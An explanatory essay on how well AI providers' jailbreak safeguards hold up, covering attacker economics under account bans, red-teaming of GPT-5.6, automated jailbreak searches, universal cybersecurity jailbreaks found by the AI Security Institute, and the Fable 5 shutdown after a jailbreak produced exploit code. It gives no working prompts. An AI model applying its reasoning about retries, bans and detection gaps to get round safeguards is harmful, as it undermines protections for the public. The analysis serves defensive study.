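A detector that someone will eventually beat can still be worth having if beating it takes long enough. In one example from *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The company had put much more work into protecting against biological misuse.

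Five hours would deter someone merely curious, but probably not an organized group. The testers were experts, so a beginner might need far longer or never succeed. But if one expert publishes a working method, others can use it without repeating the search.

Account bans slow attackers who keep trying prompts until one works. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the provider closes an account after ten refusals. An attacker then has about a 10% chance of success with each account, and needs roughly ten accounts on average. If a better classifier cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 100. Opening 100 accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a new payment card, but much less of one if each requires only a new email address.

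OpenAI can also tighten checks on an account or restrict its access without banning it. But all these measures depend on attempts being flagged, so they do nothing about an attacker whose attempts go undetected.

The sceptic's conclusion applies to a detector that stays the same, but providers retrain theirs. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly attackers find new jailbreaks and how quickly the provider fixes them. If attackers start looking for another jailbreak as soon as the provider fixes the last one, they have a working one for this share of the time:

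share of time exposed = repair time / (search time + repair time)

If repairs take two days, the service is exposed about 6% of the time when each search takes 30 days, but about 91% when each takes five hours. Repair time is counted from the moment the attacker succeeds, so it includes the time before the provider finds out. That delay could make up most of the repair time, since an attacker has no reason to report the discovery.

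### When one success isn't enough

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6, which describes who might cause severe harm and how, relies heavily on the assumption that attackers would need to succeed more than once. In biology, OpenAI is mainly concerned with novices trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon and experts who might modify a known biological threat. It worked with outside specialists to map the stages of such a project, using a respiratory virus as one example. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated help and that refusals or bans would therefore hinder them, but this hypothesis would be hard to test safely.

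In cybersecurity, OpenAI focuses on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. OpenAI judges that groups such as mid-tier states and criminal gangs currently lack some of the skills or resources to cause them. The safeguards also aim to stop smaller groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected systems.

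OpenAI argues that if every turn of an attack needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially with the number of turns. This is true if the attacker must start over after each failure, but not if the attacker can retry the failed step. If each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success, a ten-step task takes an average of 20 attempts when the attacker can retry steps and 2,046 when every failure means starting over.

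How much a ban hinders an attacker probably depends on the task. An attacker banned in the middle of a network intrusion might lose much of the work, but someone collecting written laboratory advice keeps the earlier answers and can continue from another account.

If an attacker must get past the checks repeatedly to cause harm, an isolated bypass is less worrying than a viral screenshot might suggest. This requirement offers much less protection against a universal jailbreak, and none against harms that take only one good answer, such as a convincing fraudulent email.

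### Looking for jailbreaks before attackers do

Providers try to find universal jailbreaks before attackers do, partly by paying outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's bounty programs have found a few serious weaknesses across hundreds of thousands of queries. When Fable 5 returned to service in July, the company also started a program for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

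OpenAI had four private red-teaming organizations attack GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3. As they worked, the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. A real attacker would see neither, so the testers should find weaknesses faster. OpenAI reports that before the launch it addressed everything they found.

The UK's AI Security Institute had similar access, and OpenAI also gave it the exact wording of the policy. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI let the institute switch off some protections to examine others separately, which can reveal a weak layer that a stronger one normally hides.

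In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

This is strong evidence for the sceptic, because these jailbreaks worked on the long tasks that are supposed to require repeated success. It is much less certain how long an outsider would need to find one, because the institute's testers knew the policy, could see why an attempt had failed and presumably didn't have to worry about bans.

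OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, measured in hours on Nvidia's A100 processor. That is about what 1,000 of these processors would do in a month. It tried the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking off | 83.0% |
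| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely affected the model's performance, whereas the disguises in Anthropic's tests made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. Providers therefore can't count on every jailbreak to make the model less capable.

The repairs worked against this jailbreak. But once OpenAI had found the attack and adjusted its safeguards to stop it, the attack became part of a fixed test, so the 0% doesn't show how long a new search would take to find another jailbreak. This is a good reason to keep the automated search running while the models are in use, as OpenAI says it will.

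### Scores for the model alone

OpenAI's system cards also give jailbreak scores for the model without the classifiers and monitors around it. The GPT-5.6 test is harder than a fixed list of prompts because the attacker can probe the model and change approach during a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive" and expects them to vary more when attackers have larger budgets.

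OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the improvement extends to longer tasks.

The share of these attacks that would get through the live service could be lower than the model's 8.5% failure rate, because an outside classifier may catch some that the model misses. If the classifier misses 20% of attacks and its mistakes are independent of the model's, only 1.7% get past both. But if that 20% includes every request the model answers, the full 8.5% get through. Karne's finding that monitors do better on requests the model already refuses suggests that assuming independence would be too optimistic.

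The model's own resistance can also change between versions. SecureBio found a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the biology classifiers off, that had not appeared in the equivalent test version of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported the weakness on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, eleven days before the public release.

The versions with full production safeguards got a perfect score, which is reassuring about the service as a whole. But the score doesn't show how long those safeguards would hold against someone who kept changing the requests.

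### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A jailbreak can seriously harm a provider even if it barely helps attackers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government responded to the Amazon researchers' report by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* confirms the date and says the Commerce Department applied the controls.

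Tom's Hardware reports that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic staff who weren't US citizens, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) calls this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

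The technique had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so by that measure the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new.

Part of the problem was that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Shortly after Fable's launch, someone else claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It considers four things:

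- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

Amazon's method would score low on the first of these. It would probably also score low on the third, because the researchers needed several manual steps to produce working scripts. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge. A scale like this would have given both sides something more specific to argue about, although the government might still have disagreed with Anthropic's scores.

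Whether the response was proportionate also depends on how well the safeguards worked overall. Lawfare argued in June that the case for banning all foreign access depended on how well they worked, partly because it was unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Safeguards could fit that description and still have one minor gap, but the assessment makes a worldwide shutdown harder to justify.

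Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the order. Some of that time presumably went to negotiations and government testing, so training the classifier may have taken much less. Eighteen days would be far too long to leave a dangerous jailbreak open on a running service. For the most severe cases, Anthropic now plans to start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

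Anthropic says what occasionally gets past the new classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier's block rate of more than 99% was measured against a known attack, so it can't show how long someone would need to find a variation that works.

Accepting more false flags on coding and debugging was probably a bad trade if judged only by the harm the jailbreak could do, since weaker models offered the same help. But the jailbreak had already led to a shutdown of Anthropic's best public model for almost three weeks. A provider that fears another shutdown has a reason to block more, even when the extra blocking prevents little harm. A single bypass can make headlines, while false refusals waste a little time for each of thousands of programmers.

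Uncertainty about the government's rules probably adds to that pressure. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models by October. Outsiders can't tell which models it covers, let alone whether another minor jailbreak could lead to a withdrawal.

The pressure has led to more blocking, but Anthropic also loosened some of its safeguards in August and September. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, though there may have been less serious ones. It also reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a wider safety margin. Both can be true because Anthropic doesn't count deliberate blocks within the margin as false positives.
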